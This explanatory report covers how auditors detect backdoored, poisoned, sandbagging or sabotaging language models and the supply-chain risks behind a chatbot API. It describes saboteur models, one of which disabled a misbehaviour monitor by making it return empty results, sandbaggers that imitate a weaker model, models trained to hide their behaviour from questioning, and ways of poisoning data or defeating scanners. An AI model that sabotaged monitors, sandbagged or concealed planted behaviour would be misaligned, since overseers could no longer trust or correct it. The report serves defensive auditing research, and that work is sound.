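An auditor who suspects a particular politician can test that guess by swapping in other names. Lamerton and Roger gave Petri full instructions for the 7B model, but replaced the politician with each of four others. The real politician stood out on three of Petri's four scores. In principle, an auditor with no initial guess could repeat this test for a long list of politicians and conditions.

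Testing 100 possible conditions with 100 possible politicians, at 20 conversations for each pair, would take 100 × 100 × 20 = 200,000 audits. If each takes five minutes, running them one after another would take almost two years. Running them in parallel would avoid the delay, but at a dollar each they would still cost $200,000. Lamerton and Roger call even a moderately broad search computationally prohibitive. That is certainly true for a normal penetration test, though a large AI developer could probably afford this search.

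The auditor would get an answer for this money only if the right pair were on the list. With 10,000 comparisons at the usual 5% significance threshold, about 500 harmless pairs would also look suspicious by chance, and the auditor would have to test them again.

Searching for the politician first may take less work. The five simple techniques need 150 short replies per name, so 100 names take 15,000. Based on the table, the right name would produce five to nine true confessions on the original models. On the models with diluted poison, it would produce one or none, which an auditor could easily overlook.

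### Audits that worked from outside

Other audits did much better without weights or training data. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested whether Anthropic's checks would catch a model that sabotages the company's work. They trained three saboteurs from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added two harmless models. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts per audit from about 700 seeds. Bowman, who didn't know which models were which, then had two hours to examine the results.

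He identified all five correctly. He was more than 97% confident about each saboteur and gave each harmless model less than a 50% chance of being one. In one transcript, a saboteur had to repair a crashing program that watches for misbehaviour by AI models. Its repair made the program return empty results, so the program no longer detected anything.

Petri's automatic summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Averaging over thousands of transcripts obscured the evidence against the other two, which Bowman found by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

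This is good evidence that outside testing can work when the auditor knows what kind of harm to look for and the harm isn't hidden. The researchers had not trained the sabotaging models to evade an audit, and the intent to sabotage appeared in some models' written reasoning. The sabotage also spread to some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which made it easier to find. The bank's backdoor would be harder to find on each count, since it gives a plausible wrong deadline and only for one shop.

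For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models by giving Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, each of 14 hidden behaviours in four different ways. The behaviours included flattering users, inventing citations and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers trained all the models not to confess, to make them harder to question. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run, the agent made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

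| Tools the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat, including control of the system prompt | 35.5% |
| Chat and Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Chat and automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and automated writing of users' messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and automated continuation of plain text | 58.0% |

The last three automate techniques that Lamerton and Roger also used. A helper model writes many varied prompts, sends them all and returns the results to the agent. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, these techniques gave no improvement over chat, partly because the agent seldom used them well. In two-thirds of the runs where it could have asked the model to continue plain text, it never did. This suggests that some of the zeros in the politician experiment may have come from using ten handwritten prompts rather than from a limit of black-box testing.

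One behaviour in AuditBench closely resembles a backdoor. The model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic, and behaves normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through chat. But when it used the automated tool to make the model write users' messages, the model repeatedly invented users from Anthropic. The agent followed this clue, without searching a list of possible triggers, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

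These successes depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. They trained half the models on 40,000 invented documents that described the behaviour, and the other half on conversations that showed it. They then discouraged confessions by training the models on evasive answers, and in some cases also penalised confessions. Continuing plain text succeeded more than 80% of the time on the models trained with documents. This is perhaps unsurprising, since the training text described the behaviour in words, but few attackers would write thousands of documents announcing their plan. On models trained with conversations and penalised for confessing, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

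Tools that read or change the model's internals did worse overall than the automated black-box tools. The agent often received relevant clues from these tools but failed to understand them, so the result doesn't mean that the weights contain less information. With one model that cheats on programming tasks, a tool pointed to features about the format of programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about coding and puzzles. A more capable agent or a human specialist might use the same clues better.

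Petri slightly lowered the agent's success rate. Its standard seeds mostly describe dramatic opportunities for sabotage, while AuditBench includes quieter behaviours. With Petri, the agent more often found models that agree with users' mistakes (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat), but less often found models that withhold information to protect animals (37 of 64, compared with 60). In about half the runs that used Petri's summaries, the agent used its questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself.

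The scoring was also easier than in a real audit. Every model had a problem, so an agent that always reported one never raised a false alarm.

### Harmless models that look suspicious

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on sandbagging, which means doing worse on a test than one is able to. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and two partner organisations trained two models to sandbag unless the input contained a kind of password. This works like a backdoor in reverse, because the bad behaviour is the default and the trigger switches it off. A separate team had to pick out the two sandbaggers from a set of five models. The set also included harmless models, some of which the researchers had deliberately made to look strange.

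The team had the models' weights and could use probes, which look for signs of deception in the internal activations. It mostly relied on prompting and reading transcripts because it didn't trust the probes enough. After 160 hours, it estimated how likely each model was to be sandbagging. It then had another 80 hours in which it could also train the models.

| Model | What it really was | First estimate | After training access |
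|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on security challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless small model with layers added that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

The team's first estimates were right about only one model, Oak. Even then, the team was most suspicious of Oak's results on a reasoning test where it was performing at full ability. Cedar was the only model the team said it would be confident to deploy. The team was 95% sure that Yew's mistakes were deliberate, but Yew was a copy of the small model the organisers had provided as a trustworthy comparison. The copy had extra layers to make it look bigger, so its ordinary mistakes looked deliberate.

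Training access raised the score to two out of five. One correct worked example was enough to restore Cedar's real ability, but the team ran out of time before trying this on Yew or on Oak's security challenges. Later analysis suggested it would have helped with both.

In a 40-hour practice game with simpler models, black-box methods mostly worked, though the team missed one sandbagger. For the final game, the organisers trained the sandbaggers to copy the answers of a real, weaker model, so Cedar's wrong answers looked just like an honest model's mistakes. An attacker who wants the bank's chatbot to give wrong deadlines could similarly copy the kind of error that customers already expect from a chatbot.

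The game shows that a team can spend 160 hours on a careful test, with access to the weights, and still clear a compromised model and accuse three harmless ones. It involved only five models and one team, so it can't show how often auditors fail in general.

### What the training data added

Lamerton and Roger also looked for the planted loyalty in the training data. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a random sample of 100 training conversations from each diluted dataset and asked it to rate how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5. They didn't tell it about politicians or loyalties.

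| Share of the data that was poisoned | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

Any one of these finds could start an investigation. But the same researchers learned almost nothing from questioning the finished models, even when they knew which politician was involved.

The table measures precision, the share of flagged conversations that were really poisoned. It doesn't show what share of the poisoned conversations the monitor caught. A sample of 100 from the first dataset should contain about 12 poisoned conversations, so the monitor probably gave its top rating to fewer than half of them. The apparent fall in precision could also be chance, because the counts are tiny. The 95% interval is roughly 36% to 92% for 5 out of 7, and 6% to 79% for 1 out of 3.

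The poisoned conversations were also unusually easy to recognise because they encouraged political violence. A conversation in which the bank's assistant gives a customer the wrong deadline would look harmless to a monitor that hasn't been given the bank's rules.

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, studied harder-to-see poison in services that let customers fine-tune a vendor's model on data they upload. They collected eight attacks in which each training example looks harmless on its own, and five benign fine-tuning jobs. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 audited each job 20 times with different sets of tools and gave it a risk score. The researchers then set the alarm threshold so that only 1% or 5% of audits of benign jobs would trigger an alarm.

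| What the agent could do | Attacks caught at 1% false alarms | At 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Query the models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Read the training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Do both | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Do both and run a safety test adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Use all tools | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Flagging models at random would catch 1% of the attacks in the first column and 5% in the second. Querying the models caught barely more, even though the agent could compare each model with its version from before fine-tuning, which the bank's tester cannot do.

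The training data helped because it showed the agent what to ask. In one attack, the model answers dangerous questions only if they are written in a particular cipher. If they are in English, it refuses like any other model. After reading three training examples, the agent worked out the cipher, used it to ask how to make a bomb, and decoded the model's answer. It also found a backdoor's trigger in the data. Once the agent had the data, it could do the rest by sending inputs and reading outputs, without needing the weights.

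Access to data didn't solve every case. The agent did worst on an attack whose training data consists only of number sequences written by a misbehaving model. A reader would see nothing suspicious in the numbers, but a model trained on them can pick up some of the bad behaviour.

The exact percentages are also fragile. The five honest jobs gave only 100 audits, so a 1% false alarm rate means one false alarm. With all tools, the detection rate drops from 56.2% to 6.2% if the researchers allow no false alarms. Removing only the tool for running Python code reduces the detection rate to 4.2% at a 1% false alarm rate, but hardly changes it at 5%. A single honest job with a high score can cause swings like these. Egler and colleagues got a steadier result by having another agent review ten audits of the same job and give the final score. With only the training data and the ability to query the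 models, this method caught 49.4% of the attacks without any false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit.

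## What would training data and model weights reveal?

The auditing agent that caught poisoned fine-tuning jobs only had to read small datasets. A pretraining dataset can contain hundreds of millions of documents, so a tester with access to one has to decide where to look. Testers usually start with provenance, the record of where the data came from and what people did to it.

### What the records can show

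One useful record is a hash, a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing even one character of the file will almost certainly change the hash.

| Record | What a tester can check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Whether a website has changed owner since the dataset's compilers visited it | Whether the new owner changed the content |
| Collection date | Whether someone downloaded the content before or after a known change | Changes that nobody knows about |
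| Hash | Whether a file is the same as when someone computed the hash | Whether the file was clean at that time |
| Edit history | Who changed a passage, and whether someone else soon changed it back | Bad edits that nobody noticed |

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed why these records matter in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They studied LAION-400M and nine other image datasets that list web addresses instead of storing the pictures. Users may download the pictures years after the compilers looked at them. By then, some of the domain names have expired, and anyone can buy them.

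The researchers estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. They also bought a few domains from each dataset and logged the requests that arrived, without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. To test the effect, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model misclassified the image they had targeted in 60% of cases, although the poison was only 0.00025% of the data.

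If a dataset's compilers publish a hash of every image, the downloading software can discard any image that no longer matches. Six of the datasets now do this. But websites often resize or re-encode their images, which also changes the hash. Carlini and colleagues had a 2018 copy of a dataset with 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, and 1.8 million of those no longer matched. A tester who treated every mismatch as suspicious would have to investigate 1.8 million images.

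The researchers got a much shorter list when they searched the same dataset for domains where the pictures looked different and the ownership had also changed. Among domains with more than ten images, only one met both criteria. It belonged to a domain reseller and was showing advertisements. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had carried out the attack.

Edit histories can help testers find malicious text in datasets built from periodic copies of Wikipedia. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but a copy made before then keeps the vandalised text permanently. At the time of the study, Wikipedia copied its articles in a fixed order, and Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when it would copy a particular article. They estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of the English articles, ignoring obstacles such as blocked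 accounts. A vandalised sentence in the dataset looks like any other, but a tester who has the edit history can list the passages that volunteers removed soon after the copy was made.

None of these checks would catch someone who published poisoned text on their own website before the collectors first visited, because nothing changed afterwards.

### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

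An attacker may need very few documents to poison a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The main runs used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data.

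Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's text, a measure of how unpredictable it is, with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack didn't work with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size.

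For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which here would be about 155,000 documents of the same length. Adding clean data therefore gives much less protection than that assumption implies.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack succeeded, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. A large archive of genuine support conversations therefore wouldn't necessarily protect the bank's chatbot from a small number of poisoned ones.

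More complicated behaviours may take more than 250 examples. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without further training. They didn't test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. In a separate experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. Their largest models are far smaller than the largest openly published ones.

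Later work supports part of the finding. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examines the Gaperon models, which have up to 24 billion parameters and language-switching triggers planted during pretraining. Its results show that such backdoors also work in somewhat larger models from another team. The paper investigates how the triggers work inside the models and doesn't test the 250-document count.

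### Finding 250 documents among 100 million

Suppose a tester gets a dataset of 100 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and reads 10,000 at random. The chance of seeing at least one poisoned document is

1 − (1 − 250/100,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 2.5%.

To have a 95% chance of reaching a poisoned document, a tester would have to read about 1.2 million documents. At 30 seconds each, that would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. The tester would also have to recognise that the document was poisoned.

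The previous section's data monitor, which flagged political violence, needed a sample of only 100 conversations because at least 3% of the data was poisoned. In this larger dataset, a random sample of 100 documents would include a poisoned one about one time in 4,000.

A program could check all 100 million documents instead. But if it catches 90% of the 250 poisoned ones and wrongly flags one clean document in 1,000, someone will still have to sort 225 poisoned documents from about 100,000 clean ones.

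Looking for a pattern across documents is more promising than judging each one separately. Long runs of random tokens, like those in Souly and colleagues' attack, are easy for a filter to find. If the payload is less obvious, the tester could search for rare phrases that recur in otherwise unrelated documents. This search would also turn up slogans and legal notices, and it would miss a trigger with no fixed wording.

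### Poison that looks harmless

Some poisoned data contains nothing a reader would recognise as bad. The number sequences from the previous section, which the auditing agent struggled with, are an example of subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through training examples about something unrelated. Reading more of the sequences wouldn't have helped the agent, because none of them mentions the trait.

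An inductive backdoor depends on the model generalising from examples that are individually harmless. For instance, an attacker might supply many innocent facts that together describe one notorious person. The model could then express that person's views when a certain cue appears, even though no training example contains those views or shows the harmful response to the cue.

The trigger can also be missing from the data, so a tester who found every poisoned example might still not know everything that sets off the behaviour. Souly and colleagues cite an attack by Bouaziz and colleagues that teaches a model how to respond to a secret prompt without including the prompt in the training text. In a simpler case, described in *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) poisoned training data with phrases such as "POTUS Joe" and then used "Joe Biden", which never appeared in the data, as the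 trigger. In one model, phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated the backdoor, in up to 97% of tests.

Testers also need to know whether the model really learned from the data they received. A developer could provide an incomplete dataset, or someone could have edited the weights after training. Proof-of-training-steps is meant to check the training process itself. *BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as taking checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), fine-tuning them on clean data and looking for unusual changes in the weights. The paper says that this method treats early poisoning as normal and misses backdoors planted after initial training. *BackFlush* presents a competing method, so its criticism needs independent confirmation. But proof-of-training-steps requires more access than most testers get, since even a tester with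 the final weights may not have the checkpoints.

### Reading activations

With the weights, a tester can run the model, record its activations and apply probes like those available in the sandbagging game. One common way to build a probe has four steps:

1. Write pairs of short texts that differ in one respect, such as an assistant answering "yes" or "no" when someone asks whether it is doing something dangerous.
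2. Run the model on the texts and record the activations at one layer.
3. Average the activations for each answer and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction, d = mean(yes) − mean(no).
4. For a new input with activations a, calculate the score d · a. The score is high when the activations point in the "yes" direction, and the tester chooses how high it must be to raise an alarm.

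MacDiarmid and colleagues tested probes on sleeper agents, models that researchers had trained to misbehave only after a trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the probes detected that a model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 50%. Some probes used general text pairs that contained no information about the trigger.

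This is a strong result for monitoring a model in use, but less helpful for finding an unknown backdoor. The probe can only react once someone has sent the trigger, and it doesn't identify the trigger in advance. The share of attacks caught and the share of false alarms also both depend on the threshold the tester chooses, so an AUROC can't be read as a detection rate.

Other studies have found clear signs of triggers when the researchers already knew the triggers. *LLM Forensics* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, extra networks that break activations into many features. Some features distinguished prompts with language-switching triggers from other prompts almost perfectly. But a feature that detects the trigger doesn't necessarily control the behaviour, so removing it may leave the backdoor working. In the Gaperon models, the parts that respond to the triggers also overlap substantially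 with the parts that handle ordinary French and German, so a tester can't expect to find a component that exists only for the backdoor.

Poisoning may also leave no useful signal in a particular measurement. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) studied models poisoned to insert certain content whenever they do a particular kind of task. They scored how unusual each response looked based on the model's internals, and tested whether the scores distinguished responses with the planted content from those without it. Across 9,720 responses, the AUROC was 51.9%, hardly better than guessing. This doesn't conflict with MacDiarmid and colleagues' results, which came from a different method, probes, and a different kind of attack. But it does show that success in detecting sleeper agents can't be assumed to carry over to other poisoned models.

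### Comparing the model with a reference

A tester who has a trusted earlier version of a model can look for what changed. Sun and colleagues used this approach on models that insert a chosen name, place, animal or year when doing a particular task, such as writing a short verse. These models need no trigger phrase because the task itself sets off the behaviour.

Their method starts with 4,229 prompts from 141 kinds of task. The base model, which is the version before fine-tuning, continues each prompt. Both models then read the same text, and the tester records the probabilities that each one gives to the next token at every position. To measure the difference between two sets of probabilities p and q, the researchers use the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

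D(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where m = (p + q)/2 and KL(p‖m) = Σ p log₂(p/m).

With base-2 logarithms, D is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. Suppose the text so far is "You can", the base model gives "still" a probability of 90% and "not" 10%, and the fine-tuned model gives each 50%. Then D is about 0.15.

The method picks the three tasks with the largest average difference. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes these probabilities, so in a second stage both models write answers for the three tasks. The method raises an alarm if the same new word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the base model's.

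On 108 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the method named the correct task for 56. Weak attacks partly explain this result. In half the models, the planted content appeared in at most about 59% of relevant answers. In another set, where the researchers had retrained all the weights, the method identified 15 of the 16 successful attacks and raised no false alarms on 18 clean models. In two other sets of clean models, one of 30 and one of 48 triggered a false alarm in every repeat of the test.

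This method needs no access to the weights. Sun and colleagues tested whether access would improve the search for the poisoned task:

| What they compared | Poisoned task in the top three, out of 108 models |
|---|---|
| Next-token probabilities, with the base model | 73 |
| Final-layer activations, with the base model | 25 |
| Attention outputs, with the base model | 29 |
| Either kind of internal signal, with clean fine-tuned models as an extra reference | 108 |

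Attention determines how much each part of the input affects the next token. The perfect score in the last row is less useful than it looks because the clean reference models included one trained on the same task, which a tester would rarely have. When the researchers tried the attention signal on clean models trained on the three target tasks, it also ranked those tasks first, so it was detecting what the models had been trained to do rather than whether they had been poisoned.

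In these experiments, a good reference helped more than access to the model's internals. The bank's tester still couldn't run the method through the app, because it needs the probabilities of at least the five most likely tokens from both models. The method also depends on the tester's list of tasks. When the researchers removed the poisoned task from the list, the method failed to identify most of the poisoned models correctly.

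The detection method in Rachapudi and colleagues' BackFlush system also compares a suspect model with a clean one. They observed that a model with a backdoor learns another one more easily. The tester therefore gives both models examples with a new, artificial trigger and measures the loss, which is high when a model gives the desired answer a low probability. If the suspect model's initial loss is lower than the clean model's by more than a set amount, the method reports a backdoor.

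In an experiment on Llama-3.2-1B, a model with nine planted backdoors started with a lower loss than a clean model, and the gap remained when the number of existing backdoors varied. But the paper reports no detection rate or false-positive rate, so the experiment shows a difference rather than a working detector. The backdoored model had also trained on examples like the test examples, while the clean model hadn't, so familiarity could explain the gap. A fairer comparison would include a model fine-tuned on harmless examples in the same format.

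The BackFlush paper has stronger evidence for removing backdoors than for detecting them. Its method trains the model on extra clean data and then makes it unlearn that data. On three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the share of triggered inputs that produced the planted answer fell from over 93% to below 1%. A model's owner could use this method without knowing whether a backdoor exists, but a customer testing through an API has no way to apply it.

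An attacker can also make the comparison harder. Hughes and colleagues trained backdoored models with a penalty for differing from the base model on inputs without the trigger. Backdoors that make the model's tone negative worked about 68% of the time on average when triggered, excluding the largest model tested, which had 8 billion parameters. On that model, the extra training badly damaged general ability. The penalty also mostly prevented the researchers from planting backdoors that stop a model from refusing harmful requests.

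As with CrowdStrike's findings on DeepSeek, a clear difference doesn't establish who caused it or why. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports that politically sensitive topics about China were the largest outlier in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary published model, and interprets this as deliberate censorship added after pretraining. A client looking for sabotage would have to decide whether such censorship counts as sabotage.

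### Reconstructing the trigger

A tester who has no reference model can try to recover the trigger from the suspect model itself. Trigger inversion does this by adjusting an input step by step until the model produces the harmful output. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that this works poorly for language models because text changes by whole tokens instead of tiny amounts, the tester doesn't know the target output, and the search tends to swing back and forth without settling.

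Hughes and colleagues tested three such methods on their collection of about 800 backdoored models. None recovered the planted trigger. The methods instead found jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to break its rules whether or not it has a backdoor.

Microsoft's scanner avoids this search by making the model reveal likely candidates. It works in three stages:

1. **Extract memorised text.** The scanner prompts the model with the special markers that normally structure a chat. A backdoored model often responds with fragments of its poisoned training data, which may include the trigger.
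2. **Find candidates.** The scanner picks out suspicious strings from this text.
3. **Score them.** The scanner adds each string to ordinary prompts and checks for known signs of a trigger. One sign is that the model's attention to the string hardly depends on the rest of the prompt. Another is a sharp drop in entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. If 1,000 tokens are equally likely, the entropy is about 10 bits, while a completely fixed reply has an entropy of zero.

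The scanner needs the model files but no training data, reference model or knowledge of the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports results from Microsoft's own evaluation, and Sun and colleagues later ran the released scanner on other models.

| Test | Poisoned models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, fixed harmful reply | 41 | Caught 36 |
| Microsoft, insecure code | 6 | Reconstructed a working trigger in most |
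| Sun and colleagues, explicit trigger | 4 | Caught 2 |
| Sun and colleagues, poisoned task with no trigger | 18 | Caught none |

Microsoft's evaluation also had no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but 13 models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flags 21% of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about one time in 20. If one model in 1,000 in a public repository has a backdoor, and the scanner wrongly flags just 1% of clean models, about ten of every 11 flagged models will be clean.

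The zero in the last row is expected because those models had no trigger to reconstruct. The scanner extracted fragments of the planted content from all 18, but it scored the models no higher than clean ones. The bank's backdoor would fall in between, because the shop's name is a recognisable trigger but the model can word a wrong deadline in many ways. Microsoft acknowledges that varied outputs make a trigger harder to reconstruct.

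The scanner also relies on inexact versions of the trigger often activating the backdoor. Souly and colleagues observed more precise backdoors, which mostly did not activate on similar triggers. The difference may come from how each team trained its models and which inexact versions it tried.

A simpler search works surprisingly well if the tester knows what harm to look for. Hughes and colleagues added the real trigger to about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often the harmful behaviour appeared. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

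This search takes about 3.6 million queries, or ten hours at 100 a second, and needs only the model's answers. But the researchers had put the trigger on the list and knew where in the prompt to insert it. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a random sample of 24,000 would include a one-token trigger only 24% of the time. A tester without that knowledge would have to try the whole vocabulary in several positions, and would still miss longer triggers.

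Ranking first could also mean very little. One model was supposed to label messages as safe or unsafe, but 97% of the random tokens also made it call harmful messages safe. Hughes and colleagues point out that such a model is suspicious in itself, so a client might reject it without knowing the trigger.

The weights helped separate real triggers from these false leads. The researchers measured how strongly small changes in the input altered the weights' effect on the behaviour. Real triggers reduced this sensitivity more than most jailbreaks did, so filtering by it removed most false leads and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The measurement requires access to the weights because it involves calculating how the behaviour responds to changes in them.

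Khilar's method reads a trigger token from the weights without running the model. It worked in 12 of 14 cases when the attacker left the layers it examines untouched. It failed in the two cases where the attacker trained against it, while the backdoor kept working every time. Publishing a scanner helps testers but also gives attackers something to train against. For some kinds of network, the cryptographic results described earlier rule out reliable detection even with full access to the weights.

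### Giving auditors access without giving away the model

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that outside auditors should be able to examine a model's internals and information about how the developer built it, including the training data. The methods above support much of this argument, because a tester with only a chat window can't read activations, run Microsoft's scanner or search training documents.

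Developers have serious reasons to refuse to share model weights and training data. Someone who copies the weights has the product and can run it without the developer's safeguards. The developer can't take the copy back. Training data may include personal information, licensed material or customers' conversations. Competitors can also learn from it how the developer built the model.

Casper and colleagues respond that auditors can use sensitive material without taking it away. A developer could provide an interface that runs the auditor's analysis on the developer's servers and returns the results but not the weights. It could also let auditors work on secured machines on its premises, under contracts that restrict what they may disclose. Such supervised access suits some methods better than others. A trigger scanner can run entirely on the developer's machines and return a short list of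 suspicious phrases. A search of the training data could also show the auditor only the documents it flags, but the auditor would then be unable to see what the search missed.

When an audit is supervised, the developer may limit the number of detailed results, because large numbers of them could reveal confidential information about the model. Those limits could make a thorough search impossible. The auditor also has to know that the model on the supervised machine is the one customers use. Comparing hashes of the two sets of files would help if the auditor could verify where both hashes came from.

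The theft objection doesn't apply to every system. If the bank runs an openly published model on its own servers, it already has the weights and can usually give them to the tester, even if only the original developer has the training data. If a vendor runs the model, the bank doesn't have the weights, so only the vendor can arrange access.

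## Why does an API hide the supply chain behind it?

A tester who obtained the model's weights would still have only one of the parts that produce an answer. Programs, files and services from many suppliers sit between a customer's question and the chatbot's reply, and developers design APIs so that callers don't need to know about them. A bank, for example, can switch its chatbot to another model vendor without changing the app on its customers' phones. For the same reason, an attacker could change one of the parts without any of the app's users noticing.

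### One request, part by part

Suppose a customer asks the bank's chatbot how to dispute a card payment. A typical system handles the question like this:

1. The app sends the question to the bank's own server, which adds the system prompt and searches the help documents for useful passages.
2. The server passes everything to a gateway, a program that forwards requests to one or more models, holds the access keys for them and keeps track of costs. LiteLLM is a popular open-source gateway.
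3. The gateway forwards the request to the serving software, which loaded the model's weights into memory when it started, perhaps weeks earlier. This software depends on many other packages, and each of those may depend on more.
4. The base model computes the reply. If the bank uses an adapter, the serving software combines the adapter's numbers with the base model's.
5. The model may request a tool, for example one that lists the customer's recent payments. The bank's server runs the tool and sends the result back to the model.
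6. The reply returns through the gateway. A filter, possibly from another company, may check it before the customer sees it.

If a vendor runs the model, steps 3 and 4 happen on the vendor's machines, and the vendor has its own packages and suppliers. No program needs to read the training datasets at any point, because they had their effect during training.

| Part | What a caller might see | What the caller still doesn't know |
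|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Its name or version, in a header or an error message | Whether the installed files really are that version |
| Serving software | The wording of its errors; how fast it answers | What else runs on the same machine |
| Packages | Usually nothing | Which ones the server has |
| Adapter | Perhaps a house style | Whether there is an adapter, and who trained it |
| Base model | A model name; a count of tokens used | Whether the name is correct |
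| Datasets | Occasionally a memorised passage | Nearly everything about them |
| Help documents | Quotations or links | Who wrote or edited them |
| Tools | Facts about the account; sometimes the tool's name | What code the tool runs |
| Outside providers | A company's name, in an error message or privacy notice | Which of them handled this request |

The bank can remove most of these traces. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says operators can see the gateway's version by opening its base address in a browser. A tester who could reach that address could see the version too, but the bank's tester normally reaches only the bank's own server, which can discard everything except the text of the answer.

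The model name in an API response is only a label that an operator sets in a configuration file. The gateway sends requests for that name to whichever model the file specifies. If someone edits the file to point to another model, the name in the response can stay the same.

### Compromised systems that answer normally

Attackers can hide commands in a pickle file because the format stores an object as a series of instructions for rebuilding it. One of those instructions can call a function by name, so an attacker can add a call that downloads and starts a program. When the serving software loads the file, Python runs the attacker's call and then the remaining instructions, which rebuild the genuine weights, so the chatbot gives the same answers as before.

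The safetensors format avoids this problem by storing only the numbers and a description of how to arrange them. But a model's folder can also contain Python code, which some loading software will run if the user allows it. A tester who learned that the weights were in a safe format would still have to ask about the other files.

A malicious package can steal credentials from the server because it usually has the same permissions as the program that loads it. A gateway is a tempting target because it holds the keys to several paid services. The package can read those keys and send them out over a separate network connection. The tester sees only the connection between their computer and the bank's server, and the theft doesn't have to change the chatbot's answers, so the tester may see no sign of it.

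The third possibility is that an attacker replaces the model or the adapter with a backdoored one, which answers normally until the trigger appears. An adapter is particularly easy to overlook because it leaves the base model's files alone. For one table of weights W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a LoRA adapter might supply two narrow tables, B (4,096 × 8) and A (8 × 4,096). The server then uses

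W′ = W + BA.

B and A together have 65,536 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in W. The chatbot can behave differently even if every number in W is exactly as the original developer published it. Some tests can detect a replaced model by comparing its answers with a reference model's, but only if they include questions that the two models answer differently.

### The LiteLLM packages, March 2026

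On March 24, 2026, someone uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to the package registry PyPI. According to LiteLLM, the added code looked for cloud credentials, database passwords, SSH keys (which give access to other machines) and environment variables, the settings where developers often keep secrets. It encrypted what it found and sent it to an address that contained LiteLLM's name but didn't belong to the company.

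In LiteLLM version 1.82.7, the malicious code was in the gateway program. Version 1.82.8 also had a separate file that ran every time Python started, according to Coopersmith's post to a security mailing list, *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added* (2026). A machine with this version could run the malware even if no one used LiteLLM.

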